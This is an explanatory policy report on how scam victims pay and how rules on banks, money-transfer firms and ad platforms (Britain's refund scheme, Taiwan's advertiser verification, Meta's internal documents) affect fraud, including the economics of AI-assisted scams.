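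The most useful evidence on fraud as a whole is what victims tell the FTC about how they paid. Payments by gift card grew first. The FTC reported in 2018 that 26% of people who had lost money to fraud that year had paid with a gift card or reloadable card, up from 7% in 2015. The victim reads out the numbers on the back of the card, and the fraudster spends or resells the balance.

The rise in gift card payments looks like displacement. People don't normally pay their taxes or a grandson's bail with gift cards, so fraudsters must have chosen the method. During those years, the FTC banned telemarketers from taking cash transfers and Western Union was tightening its checks. But gift cards also suited the fake tax agents who were active at the time, so enforcement may explain only part of the rise.

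The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, tracked what happened next in more than 14 million reports from 2020 to 2024, focusing on the five costliest kinds of scam: investment, romance, online shopping, and posing as a business or as a government agency. In all five, the share of paying victims who used cheques, cash or money transfers fell. The share who used gift cards fell sharply in the two impersonation scams. The share who used bank transfers, cryptocurrency and payment apps rose in every kind except online shopping. Because payments shifted within each kind of scam, the rapid growth of investment scams can't fully explain the change.

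Americans were also changing how they paid for ordinary things, and the Fed's economists suggest that the popularity of payment apps and the spread of Bitcoin cash machines may explain the trend. Habit is a good explanation for payment apps, since somebody who already uses Zelle to split a restaurant bill needs little persuasion to pay a stranger with it. Banking Dive (2025) reports that fraud complaints involving payment apps rose from 65,320 in 2023 to 90,571 in 2024. Habit explains cryptocurrency less well, since few Americans buy anything ordinary with it. When a fake government official asks for bitcoin, the fraudster has picked the method. To separate the two explanations, researchers could divide the fraud on each payment method by the lawful money moving through it. If the rate stays flat while the method grows, fraud is following customers, and if the rate climbs, fraudsters are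 moving there.

A payment method's share of losses can also fall while the amount lost through it rises. Losses in the Fed's data rose from $2.6 billion to $8.9 billion, so if a method's share halved, losses through it would still have grown by about 70%. Romance fraudsters still use the old methods. In 2024, 35% of their paying victims used cash, cheques or money transfers, more than any other group of methods.

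The newer methods can carry much larger sums. In the Fed's data for 2024, the average reported loss was $14,000 by cash, cheque or money transfer, $30,000 by cryptocurrency and $44,000 by bank transfer. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* gives an average of $62,604 for the cryptocurrency complaints that the FBI received in 2025. Some of this gap reflects the kind of fraud, because a fake investment can take a victim's pension, but a fake lottery fee usually can't. But if pressure on money transfers pushed some fraudsters towards bank accounts and cryptocurrency, their later victims may have lost more than their earlier ones.

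The complaint data must also lack a payment method for at least about a third of the money reported lost in 2024. Reported losses totaled $12.5 billion, and victims lost more by bank transfer and cryptocurrency than by all other methods combined (FTC, 2025). Bank transfers accounted for $2.09 billion and cryptocurrency ranked second (Payments Dive, 2025), so the two together came to less than $4.2 billion, and losses by all known methods came to less than $8.4 billion. The ranking was the same in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

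### Closing a market on Telegram

Cryptocurrency has chokepoints too. The largest known one was Cambodia's Huione Group, which ran payment services and a market on the messaging app Telegram called Huione Guarantee. Launderers, sellers of stolen data and makers of fake investment websites left deposits and advertised their services there. Buyers paid in Tether, which the market held until they confirmed delivery. Criminals can't sue each other, so they will pay a middleman both sides trust. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $27 billion in transactions through the market.

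On 1 May 2025 FinCEN proposed to cut Huione off from the US financial system. US law lets FinCEN bar American banks from holding accounts that serve a foreign institution, including accounts of other foreign banks that pass on its payments. FinCEN said Huione had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, and tied $336 million of this to scams and $37 million to North Korean hacking. The ban became final that October.

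Telegram acted sooner, removing the market's channels on 13 May 2025, and the market announced that it was closing. Its vendors moved to Tudou Guarantee, a smaller Telegram market in which Huione had bought a 30% stake a few months earlier. Elliptic found that by late June Tudou was handling about as much money a day as Huione's market had before the closure. Tudou wound down its public groups in January 2026, soon after Cambodia arrested the Prince Group's chairman, but similar markets were still open.

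After Telegram removed one of the largest known criminal marketplaces, the trade recovered in about six weeks. The vendors kept their wallets, customers and reputations and needed only a new channel, which, like a spammer's web address, was easier to replace than a bank account. Huione's payment business was harder to replace. In December 2025 it suspended withdrawals in Phnom Penh, which left ordinary Cambodians unable to withdraw their savings.

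### What honest customers pay

Those savers illustrate the main objection to punishing payment companies. A company can avoid penalties by catching fraudsters, but dropping every customer who resembles one is often cheaper.

The best-known American dispute is over Operation Choke Point, in which the Justice Department began investigating banks in 2013 for processing fraudulent merchants' payments. The first bank to settle, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million. Prosecutors alleged that it had ignored signs of fraud while a payment processor drew about $2.4 billion from people's accounts. Four Oaks was a reasonable target, but a bank regulator had also published a list of high-risk trades that included lawful payday lenders and sellers of guns and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes. Lawful businesses complained that banks were closing their accounts. The regulator withdrew the list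 in 2014, and the department declared the operation over in 2017. An internal review found no misconduct by the department's lawyers, but banks didn't need an order to drop these customers, because even a slight risk of a federal investigation can outweigh the little profit a small merchant brings.

Migrants who send money home have more to lose. In February 2015 a California bank that handled much of the money Somali Americans sent to their families closed the transfer companies' accounts. Somalia had almost no banks that could take over. According to the World Bank, sending $200 abroad costs about 6.5% on average, and nearly 9% to sub-Saharan Africa. Fewer companies and more checks tend to raise these costs.

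Fraud is a tiny part of this traffic. Western Union moved about $82 billion for consumers in 2015, and its fraud complaints averaged about $54 million a year. Even if only a tenth of the fraud led to a complaint, more than 99% of the money was legitimate. The 1% test in Western Union's order is crude because it measures a country's share of the world's complaints and ignores how many transfers the country handles. A country that receives 10% of all transfers and accounts for 1% of complaints has a tenth of the average fraud rate, yet its people face the extra checks permanently.

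The agent rules are much better targeted. Suspending Mexico's 137 worst locations in 2012 would have removed the places behind most of the reported fraud and left more than 99% of locations open. Fraudsters would have looked for other agents, but those agents would have started to draw complaints too. A country test based on complaints per dollar transferred, with a way for countries to get off the list, would keep most of the protection and do less harm to honest families.

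### Can AI cash out?

AI has made it cheap to persuade victims, so fraudsters have more payments to collect. In the worked example of the fraudster with a million contacts, switching from a human's narrow campaign to AI's wide one raises the takings from $20,000 to $100,000. Collecting five times as much money from five times as many victims takes more accounts, because banks close an account once enough victims complain about it.

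Scams that Chainalysis linked to AI vendors received about nine times as many payments a day as other scams. This is consistent with AI increasing the demand for laundering, but large gangs may simply buy more AI. Nobody has measured any extra demand. Consumer Federation of America (2026) puts losses to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, but this appears to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by seven to allow for unreported cases.

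If accounts become scarce, launderers can charge more. If they take 10% of the money, the wide AI campaign, which spends $2,000 on conversations, earns $88,000. If pressure on payment firms pushed the launderers' cut to 50%, the campaign would earn $48,000. The fraud would still be profitable, but it would support fewer people and attract fewer newcomers. The same increase would cut the profit of the human with the absurd email from $16,000 to $8,000. Raising the cost of cashing out therefore hurts both, while making conversation more expensive would mainly hurt the fraudster who relies on it.

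AI can take over some of the launderers' work. It can help invent a customer to open an account, write an invoice that explains a transfer, answer a bank's questions and split a payment among many accounts. It can't collect cash at a counter, and a new program has no reputation or deposit to reassure a stranger about to hand over $50,000. Thomas, Huang and colleagues, in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, describe online crime as a loose federation of specialists who sell each other services. A gang that automates its message writing still depends just as much on the specialist who moves its money, and it probably has more money to move.

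Western Union's duty to block recipients after a complaint works less well against fraudsters who invent a new identity for each payment. Counting complaints by payout location still works, because 15 victims who paid 15 invented names at the same shop produce 15 complaints about that shop. Banks could likewise count fraud reports by branch, by method of opening accounts and by partner firm that brings in customers. Cryptocurrency exchanges and the dealers who turn coins into cash could do the same, but a private wallet has no business behind it to suspend.

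## Does making banks repay victims reduce fraud?

A bank can find its own mule accounts by counting fraud reports, but it has little reason to look while other banks' customers bear the losses. Since October 2024, Britain has made payment firms refund most victims of authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the payment. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country did so. An official evaluation found that losses on domestic transfers fell by about a fifth in the first year, but the banks' own count of all authorised fraud has kept rising.

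### Why put the loss on banks?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With a fraudulent payment, that is often a bank. The victim hears a persuasive story and may never have heard one like it. The victim's bank can see, for example, that the customer has never sent £8,000 to a stranger before, and the receiving bank can see that the account is three weeks old and that money leaves it within minutes of arriving.

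Suppose a screening system costs a bank £1 million a year and would prevent £3 million of fraud a year. If victims bear the losses, the bank gains little by buying it. If the bank has to refund them, buying the system saves it a net £2 million a year.

Refunding victims doesn't take money back from the fraudster, so it reduces fraud only if it leads banks to stop more payments. UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks, also argues that refunds alone can't stop criminals, and wants technology and phone companies to contribute. It reports that 66% of cases start online and 17% start with a call or text. The online cases are mostly small and account for only 32% of the money lost.

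### How the British scheme works

Many large British banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the Payment Systems Regulator, reports that in 2023 the code's members repaid 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside it repaid 17%. ("APP" stands for "authorised push payment", the British term for a transfer that the customer makes.)

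The compulsory scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It covers payments between British accounts made by Faster Payments, the system behind most online bank transfers, or by CHAPS, which carries large transfers. The firm that sent the money must normally refund the victim within five business days, and then collects half of the refund from the firm that received it. Making the receiving firm pay half was the bigger change, because until then a firm that held a mule account usually lost nothing.

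Firms must refund up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it shortly before the scheme began. The lower cap still covers more than 95% of the money in eligible claims. A firm may deduct up to £100, and may refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

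Victims must also claim within 13 months of the last payment. That could shut out many people who put money into fake investments. A company that handles refund claims found that its clients took 18 months on average to report an investment fraud.

The scheme does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers to another account in the victim's own name. Fraudsters can exploit these gaps. *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes callers who persuade people to move their savings to their own account at a different bank. The money then often disappears through a cryptocurrency wallet.

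The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), Frontier Economics and UK Finance publish different refund rates because they count different losses:

| Source | Period | Share repaid | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator | October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Claims that firms accept as covered |
| Frontier Economics | January to September 2025 | 65%, up from 54% before the scheme | Confirmed frauds on consumers through Faster Payments |
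| UK Finance | 2025 | 61% | All authorised fraud, including payments abroad and by businesses |

The 88% figure covers only victims who qualify, and Cavaglieri warned in *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms* in September 2026 that many don't. The regulator's figures support her. Firms judged 301,500 of the 438,300 claims they received in the first 18 months to be in scope, and turned away the rest, nearly a third. Some of those were probably disputes with genuine sellers, which the scheme doesn't cover. The share turned away was similar in the first nine months, at 30%, according to an earlier article by Cavaglieri.

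### Did losses fall?

Frontier Economics found that monthly fraud losses were 21% lower in the scheme's first 12 months than in April to December 2023, after adjusting for the usual summer peak. That is equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell by 12%. The monthly figures came from firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments. Frontier left out the nine months between the two periods because firms were already preparing for the scheme. It dated each fraud by when the victim paid, and counted only losses reported within six months of the payment because victims of the latest frauds had had less time to come forward.

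UK Finance reports the opposite trend, with losses to authorised fraud rising 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. It dates a fraud by when the bank closes the claim, so an investment fraud from 2023 can appear in the 2025 total. The total also includes payments that the scheme doesn't cover.

Frontier's method is better for testing the rule, but it misses frauds that victims take more than six months to notice, which made up about a fifth of reported losses in 2023. UK Finance objected in July 2026 that romance fraud victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being defrauded. The 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about romance and investment fraud, for which UK Finance's 2025 totals rose by 23% and 40% respectively.

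More recent figures are worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance's count for the first half of 2026, when losses to authorised fraud rose 22% on a year earlier, to £316 million, and cases rose 25%. Late reporting can't easily explain all of this. About a quarter of the increase in losses came from advance-fee fraud, where cases more than doubled and losses rose 73%, to £34 million. Its victims, such as people who pay a fee for a loan that never comes, usually find out sooner than victims of investment fraud. Frontier's data, which end in September 2025, also show the number of fraudulent payments rising again in spring and summer that year, though mostly for small amounts.

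It is harder to show that the rule caused the first-year fall. Ramsey, in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, credits the rule with helping, and the differences between firms support this. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Many of the firms with the highest rates had been outside the voluntary code, so the rule raised their costs most. One of them told the evaluators that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls.

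But a firm's unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average even when nothing changes. The rule also applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. Chance alone probably wouldn't produce cuts of 52% to 94% at all five firms, so the rule very likely explains some of the fall, though nobody can say how much. A stronger test would compare former members of the code with non-members month by month, since the rule changed much more for non-members.

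### Fraud outside the scheme

Frontier Economics estimates that losses on payments abroad from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Fraudulent payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. However, these had been growing since mid-2023, and many are already in the data behind the £73 million. Most people the evaluators interviewed thought fraudsters were adapting to the rule.

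The timing complicates this, because the scheme was in force for less than three months of 2024. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that losses on all payments abroad nearly doubled that year, from £25.9 million to £49.9 million. About half the rise came before the scheme could have had much direct effect. Some of that earlier rise may still be displacement, because banks were already tightening their domestic controls.

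The scheme costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in screening, claims handling and administration, so whether it pays for itself depends on how much fraud it prevents.

| Annual effect | Running net benefit |
|---|---|
| £73 million less domestic fraud, minus firms' costs | £17 million to £29 million |
| Add £18 million for frauds not yet reported | £35 million to £47 million |
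| Subtract £39 million for the rise in payments abroad | −£4 million to £8 million |
| Subtract £6 million to £25 million for delays to honest customers | −£29 million to £2 million |

Frontier's calculation stops at the third row. The last row uses the regulator's forecast from before the scheme, which Frontier mentions but leaves out of its calculation. Frontier still thinks the scheme has a net benefit, because AI and the growth of online payments would have pushed fraud up without the scheme. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The table excludes refunds, which are worth an extra £39 million a year to victims, because they move money from banks to victims without adding to the total.

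### Careless customers, blocked payments and small firms

Banks have long worried that customers who expect a refund will take less care. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for carelessness, and fewer than 1% because the customer had invented the fraud. Those low figures may partly reflect how hard either is to prove, as some firms told the evaluators. The banks' concern also remains mostly untested because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the scheme existed, and the rest had no reason to take less care because of it.

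Low awareness also means the scheme hasn't yet paid out all it could. Only half of victims ask for their money back, so banks have less incentive to prevent fraud than intended.

Honest customers face more questions and delays, mainly when they send money abroad or buy cryptocurrency. Use of Faster Payments has continued to grow, so the scheme hasn't driven people away from bank transfers. But it can still seriously harm a few people, such as a small trader whose bank freezes the account used to pay wages. Frontier had no measure of how many legitimate payments firms stopped, but firms could supply one from their records of payments they held and later released.

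Small firms have also complained about the cost. Total refunds across the market didn't change, because lower losses offset the higher refund rate. Changes in individual firms' yearly refunds ranged from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise. Three firms had substantial increases relative to their size, and one now pays an extra 2.6% of its revenue. Frontier found no clear evidence that firms had left the market, but a year is a short time to look for it.

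Driving out a weak firm might even reduce fraud. The most exposed firms received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their total payments, as the least exposed. If such a firm can't afford to screen its accounts, victims at other banks have been subsidising it. The drawback is that fewer small firms compete with the big banks, which matters most to customers the big banks turn away.

### Who else could pay?

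Singapore, Australia and the EU have drawn up rules that can put costs on phone companies or online platforms as well as banks. All of these rules protect victims of authorised fraud less fully than Britain's do.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. It covers phishing in which the thief makes the payment, but excludes payments that victims make themselves, which account for about four-fifths of scam cases in Singapore. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending instant alerts, it bears the whole loss. If the bank did its job but the phone company failed to block scam texts, the phone company pays. If both did what they should, the victim bears the loss. Scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million, but the framework can explain only a little of that drop because it leaves out most scams.

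Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. It requires designated banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of more than A$50 million for serious failures. Victims can seek compensation from any firm that broke its duties, but have no automatic right to a refund. The duties start only once the government designates an industry, and in late 2025 it was still consulting on how to do that. Reported losses had fallen by 26% before the law existed, from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to A$2.03 billion in 2024. Losses reported to the government's Scamwatch service then rose by 28% in early 2025.

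Australia's 2024 fall was larger than Britain's 21%, and Australia had no compulsory refunds. A fall of about a fifth can therefore happen without a refund rule, but the two figures are based on different methods, so they aren't evidence that Australia's approach works better.

EU lawmakers agreed on a Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, which will apply after a transition of more than a year. A bank will have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as that bank, if they report the fraud to the police. It will also be liable if it failed to use the required fraud controls. An online platform that was told about fraudulent content and left it up will have to reimburse the bank for the resulting refunds. The bank, rather than the victim, will have to prove the platform's failure, which a firm with lawyers and many similar cases is well placed to do. The pressure for action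 is considerable. *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that more than 10% of people in Ireland said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019.

In *Fraud in Focus*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, Sanchez-Adams (2025) explains that the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects people from transfers "initiated by a person other than the consumer". Someone whose password is stolen can therefore get the money back, but someone who was tricked into sending it usually can't. Banks in the Zelle payment network have voluntarily refunded some victims of impostors since 2023.

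The federal consumer finance regulator sued Zelle's operator and three large banks in December 2024, but dropped the case after the administration changed. New York's attorney general then sued the operator, alleging that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion from Zelle users between 2017 and 2023. Sanchez-Adams wants Congress to split the loss between the sending and receiving banks, as Britain does. She also wants clear deadlines for banks that freeze innocent people's accounts, since automated fraud checks already lock some innocent customers out.

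### Name checks and payment delays

British firms recover only 16% of the money they refund, so a refund rule has to work mainly by stopping payments before they leave. Two common tools are checking the recipient's name and delaying the payment.

In a name check, the bank compares the name the customer enters for the payee with the name on the account, and reports a match, a near match or no match. Britain's largest banking groups introduced these checks in 2020, covering about 90% of payments. Losses to authorised fraud still rose by 39% in 2021, from £421 million to £583 million. Losses might have been higher without the checks, since the pandemic had moved much of life online, but the checks were clearly not enough to prevent the rise. SurePay, a Dutch company that sells name checks, has claimed a fall of about 80% in false-invoice fraud in the Netherlands. Euro-area banks have had to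 offer a similar check since October 2025.

Name checks work best against false invoices, because the customer knows whom they mean to pay. They help less with purchase frauds, which are 71% of British cases, because a buyer who has never met the seller has no name to compare. A romance fraudster can explain a mismatched name by saying that the account belongs to a colleague. The checks also make Frontier's results harder to interpret, because smaller British firms were adding them in October 2023 and October 2024, around the start of the refund scheme.

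Delaying a payment gives the victim time to discover the fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. In the riskiest cases, specialist staff phone the customer and try to persuade them that they are being deceived. When transfers rapidly drain more than half of a large account, Singapore's banks must hold or block them for at least 24 hours unless the customer confirms them. Since July 2025, Singapore's police can also order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe that they are being defrauded.

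No study has isolated the effect of delays. One British firm lost about half what it had forecast after introducing payment holds, but it made the forecast itself and introduced new warnings and screening software at the same time. In 2025, British losses to criminals posing as banks or police fell by 12%, while romance fraud losses rose. Delays may have contributed to this difference. A fake police officer needs the victim to panic for an hour, so a day's delay can ruin the fraud, whereas a romance fraudster has spent months building trust and can explain a delay away. Banks could measure the effect of delays by holding borderline payments for random lengths of time and comparing how many customers cancel.

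### A cloned voice, and a payment abroad

Suppose a scammer calls a woman using an AI imitation of her daughter's voice, and she sends the equivalent of £5,000 to pay for a lawyer after a supposed car accident. Who bears the loss depends on where she banks and where the money goes.

| Where she banks | Payment within the country | Payment abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The two payment firms, about half each | The woman |
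| Singapore | The woman | The woman |
| Australia, once the duties apply | The woman, unless a bank, phone company or platform broke its duties | The same, but the foreign bank has no duties |
| EU, once the regulation applies | The woman, unless her bank failed to use the required controls | The same |
| United States | The woman | The woman, unless she cancels within 30 minutes and nobody has received the money |

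The EU would require a bank to refund a scam victim if the cloned voice belonged to one of the bank's employees, but not if it belonged to her daughter. Banks have less reason to check payments they wouldn't have to refund, which benefits fraudsters.

Britain's scheme works best for the cloned-voice case because the refund doesn't depend on how the fraudster persuaded her. Her bank could still try to argue that she was grossly negligent, but that would be hard because few people can reliably spot a cloned voice. As AI makes frauds more convincing, British banks will probably have fewer grounds for refusing refunds and bear more of the loss. Calabresi's argument supports that result, because AI makes the fraud harder for her to spot but doesn't make a three-week-old account that forwards money within minutes look any less suspicious to a bank. A fraudster who uses AI to open an account in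 the daughter's name would get past the name check, but not a check on the account's activity.

So far, fraudsters who pose as relatives seem to take a small share of the money lost to authorised scams. Santander (2026) says its British customers lost £160,000 to "Hi Dad" scams in the first half of the year, out of about £36 million in total. "Hi Dad" scams have typically used text messages, and a cloned voice may work better.

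Payments abroad are a bigger gap in the British scheme. The woman's bank can't collect half the refund from a bank in Hong Kong, but Britain could still make her bank refund its own half, which would give it a reason to question the transfer before sending the money. At the 2025 level of losses, that would cost British banks at most £30 million a year. Migrants who send money home would also face more questions, so the rule would work better if it exempted regular payments to the same relative.

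## What happens when platforms must answer for scam advertisements?

British banks complain that they pay for frauds that mostly begin online. A platform can stop such a fraud before any bank can by refusing to run the fraudster's advert, but it earns money each time it shows one. Taiwan has gone furthest in holding platforms responsible, by threatening a fine for every scam advert from an advertiser the platform hadn't identified. Scam adverts became rarer in Taiwan, but Meta's system showed many of them to people in other countries instead.

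### From a new account to a WhatsApp group

Most of what outsiders know about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram comes from internal documents of their owner, Meta, that Reuters reviewed in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces two of the resulting articles, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management republished a third, about Meta's dealings with regulators. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the documents present a selective view that distorts the company's approach to fraud.

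A fraudster starts by opening an account, which requires an email address or phone number and a name and birthdate that Meta may never check. Thomas Kehl, who founded the German financial education site Finanzfluss, has often found his face in scam adverts. He says the fraudsters build up accounts over several weeks, put large budgets behind them and then publish large numbers of adverts in a single day (Scheibchen, 2026, *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher*).

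A fraudster uploads pictures and text, and chooses which countries and kinds of people to target. Meta's automated systems review the advert and estimate how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster. If the estimate is at least 95%, Meta bans the advertiser. Below that, Meta charges suspected fraudsters extra, which it calls a "penalty bid", in the auction that decides whose advert each user sees. If Meta's estimates are accurate, about nine of every ten advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and Meta lets all ten continue. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

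Ad targeting helps fraudsters find victims. People who click on a scam advert are likely to see more, because Meta's system treats the click as a sign of interest. The absurd story in the Nigerian scam email put off everyone except the people most likely to pay. The advertising system can do some of that sorting without such a story.

A click leads to a fake website that asks for payment details, or to a WhatsApp chat where a scammer starts persuading the victim. One man lost about €50,000 after chatting with someone posing as Thomas Kehl. He found the real Kehl on LinkedIn and angrily told him that his share tips had ruined him.

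Meta's staff estimated that the company showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is about $1.30 per thousand views, so a fraudster could reach a million people for roughly $1,300. The wide AI campaign in the earlier worked example took $100,000 from a million people. Adverts may draw far fewer responses than emails, but a fraudster with that margin could easily afford a penalty bid. The higher price can still make the fraudster lose some auctions, and Stone says scam reports fell in tests after Meta introduced penalty bids.

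### What advertiser verification changes

Advertiser verification is an identity check that a platform must complete before it runs an advertiser's adverts. Since 2018, Meta has required it for political adverts in the United States, asking for an identity document and a confirmed US address. Google started extending verification to all its advertisers in 2020 and says it has checked more than 90% of them. Stone says 70% of Meta's revenue comes from advertisers it considers verified.

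Verifying advertisers' identities stops a banned fraudster from returning the same day with just a new email address. He needs another identity that will pass the check, and police who investigate have a name to start from. An advertiser who passes the check can still run dishonest adverts, so verification works only if the platform also bans people who do.

New accounts are the obvious place to start, because Meta's staff found in 2022 that seven in ten newly active advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or shoddy products. In April 2025 an internal review of online communities where fraudsters discuss their work concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. This is consistent with Google's wider use of verification, but the reviewers gave no reason for the difference.

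Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could cost up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. According to Meta's internal documents, it decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denies that the company's policy is to act only when forced.

### A fine for every advert

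In 2023, after a sharp rise in adverts for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law that made platforms verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but its response over the following months didn't satisfy regulators. In 2024 they extended verification to all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened the company with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert it ran.

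The staff calculated that these fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, which made leaving the market cheaper than disobeying. Adverts that broke Meta's rules brought in about $342 million a year there, or 18% of its advertising revenue in Taiwan, which implies a total of about $1.9 billion. About 10,600 fines a year, or 29 a day, would have used up all of that revenue, and fewer would have wiped out the profit.

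Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines. In 2025 Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations, a trivial sum for Meta, so the threat seems to have mattered much more than the fines. Elsewhere, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam adverts. Its staff noted that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. A company can budget for a settlement more easily than for a fine like Taiwan's, which would have grown with every advert.

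### A fall of 29% or of 96%?

In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut the rate of investment scam adverts by 96% and of impersonation adverts by 94% over a year. These figures measure different things, so both can be right.

Meta's results and the ministry's don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam adverts of all kinds, while the ministry's figures cover only investment and impersonation scams and reflect a whole year of measures. Besides verification, these included an AI system that scans adverts on Meta's platforms, a website where people can report fraudulent ones, and partnerships with companies to detect scams. Suppose, for illustration, that investment and impersonation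 scams made up 30% of all scam adverts in Taiwan. Cutting them by 95% would reduce the total by about 29% if the number of other scam adverts, such as those for fake shops and miracle cures, stayed the same.

Verification alone probably didn't cause the 96% reduction. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to the total amount, verified advertisers produced a third of it, and rejecting all the others would have removed at most two-thirds. Scanning, reports from the public and the threat of fines must have caused much of the rest of the reduction.

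The ministry's figures also depend on what it can detect, and fraudsters who learn how the scanner works may avoid it without leaving Facebook. More importantly, both results count adverts, not victims. Taiwan could settle the question by publishing how much money people lost to frauds that began with an advert and to other frauds, before and after the rules changed.

### Where the blocked adverts went

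Advertisers can choose several countries for the same campaign. When Meta couldn't show an unverified advertiser's adverts in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the campaign's other countries. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. A document from March 2025 described the money as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and noted that the same "would go for harm as well."

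Meta's software moved the fraud automatically, with no effort from the fraudsters, whereas the operators of a scam compound have to find a new building and move their workers. Staff wrote that unless verification was "enforced globally", Meta would be relocating scams rather than fighting them. A briefing prepared for the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw it, and Stone said he couldn't either.

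Taiwan's 29% therefore overstates the worldwide effect of verification. Platforms could easily close this gap. When they refuse an advertiser in one country, they could suspend its whole campaign until it passes the check. Meta's staff thought they could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. They planned to announce a worldwide goal in the first half of 2025, but postponed and then cancelled the announcement.

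Stone told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools with more impact. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. User reports are a weak measure because users who get no response have little reason to report again. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that people were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these.

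### Promises, orders and investigations

Japan considered making advertiser verification compulsory in 2024, when scam adverts with AI-made celebrities were flooding Facebook and Instagram. Officials checked Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of adverts. Meta's staff found out which celebrity names and keywords people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts that came up. Soon the searches found none for four days in a row. A leading legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan didn't make verification compulsory.

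Stone says there is nothing misleading about this, because Meta also removed the adverts from its platforms. The removals protected the people who would have seen them. But once staff had cleaned up the searches that regulators used, the results no longer showed how common scam adverts were elsewhere on the platform. Regulators would learn more if an independent body checked a random sample of the adverts people see.

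Hong Kong chose a voluntary agreement. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that "skillful negotiations" had led Hong Kong to relax rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta and Google signed an anti-scam charter instead, and the lobbyist noted that its final wording contained no new commitments. Hong Kong's financial regulators said that verification is one of many ways to protect investors and that they have no power to impose it.

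Voluntary efforts can work, but a company can also stop them. In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with its advertisers in China, when scams and other banned content made up about 19% of its $18 billion in sales to them. The team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The fall and rebound are better evidence than Taiwan's figures that a platform can reduce these adverts when it tries. Stone says the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

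Singapore requires verification and also orders platforms to act against particular tactics. In September 2025 its police ordered Meta to act against scammers impersonating government officials on Facebook. The maximum fine was S$1 million, about four times the size of Taiwan's fines, plus a further sum for each day of delay. Such orders can cover adverts that a platform's own rules don't. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its policies and that the rest broke the spirit of those policies but not the letter.

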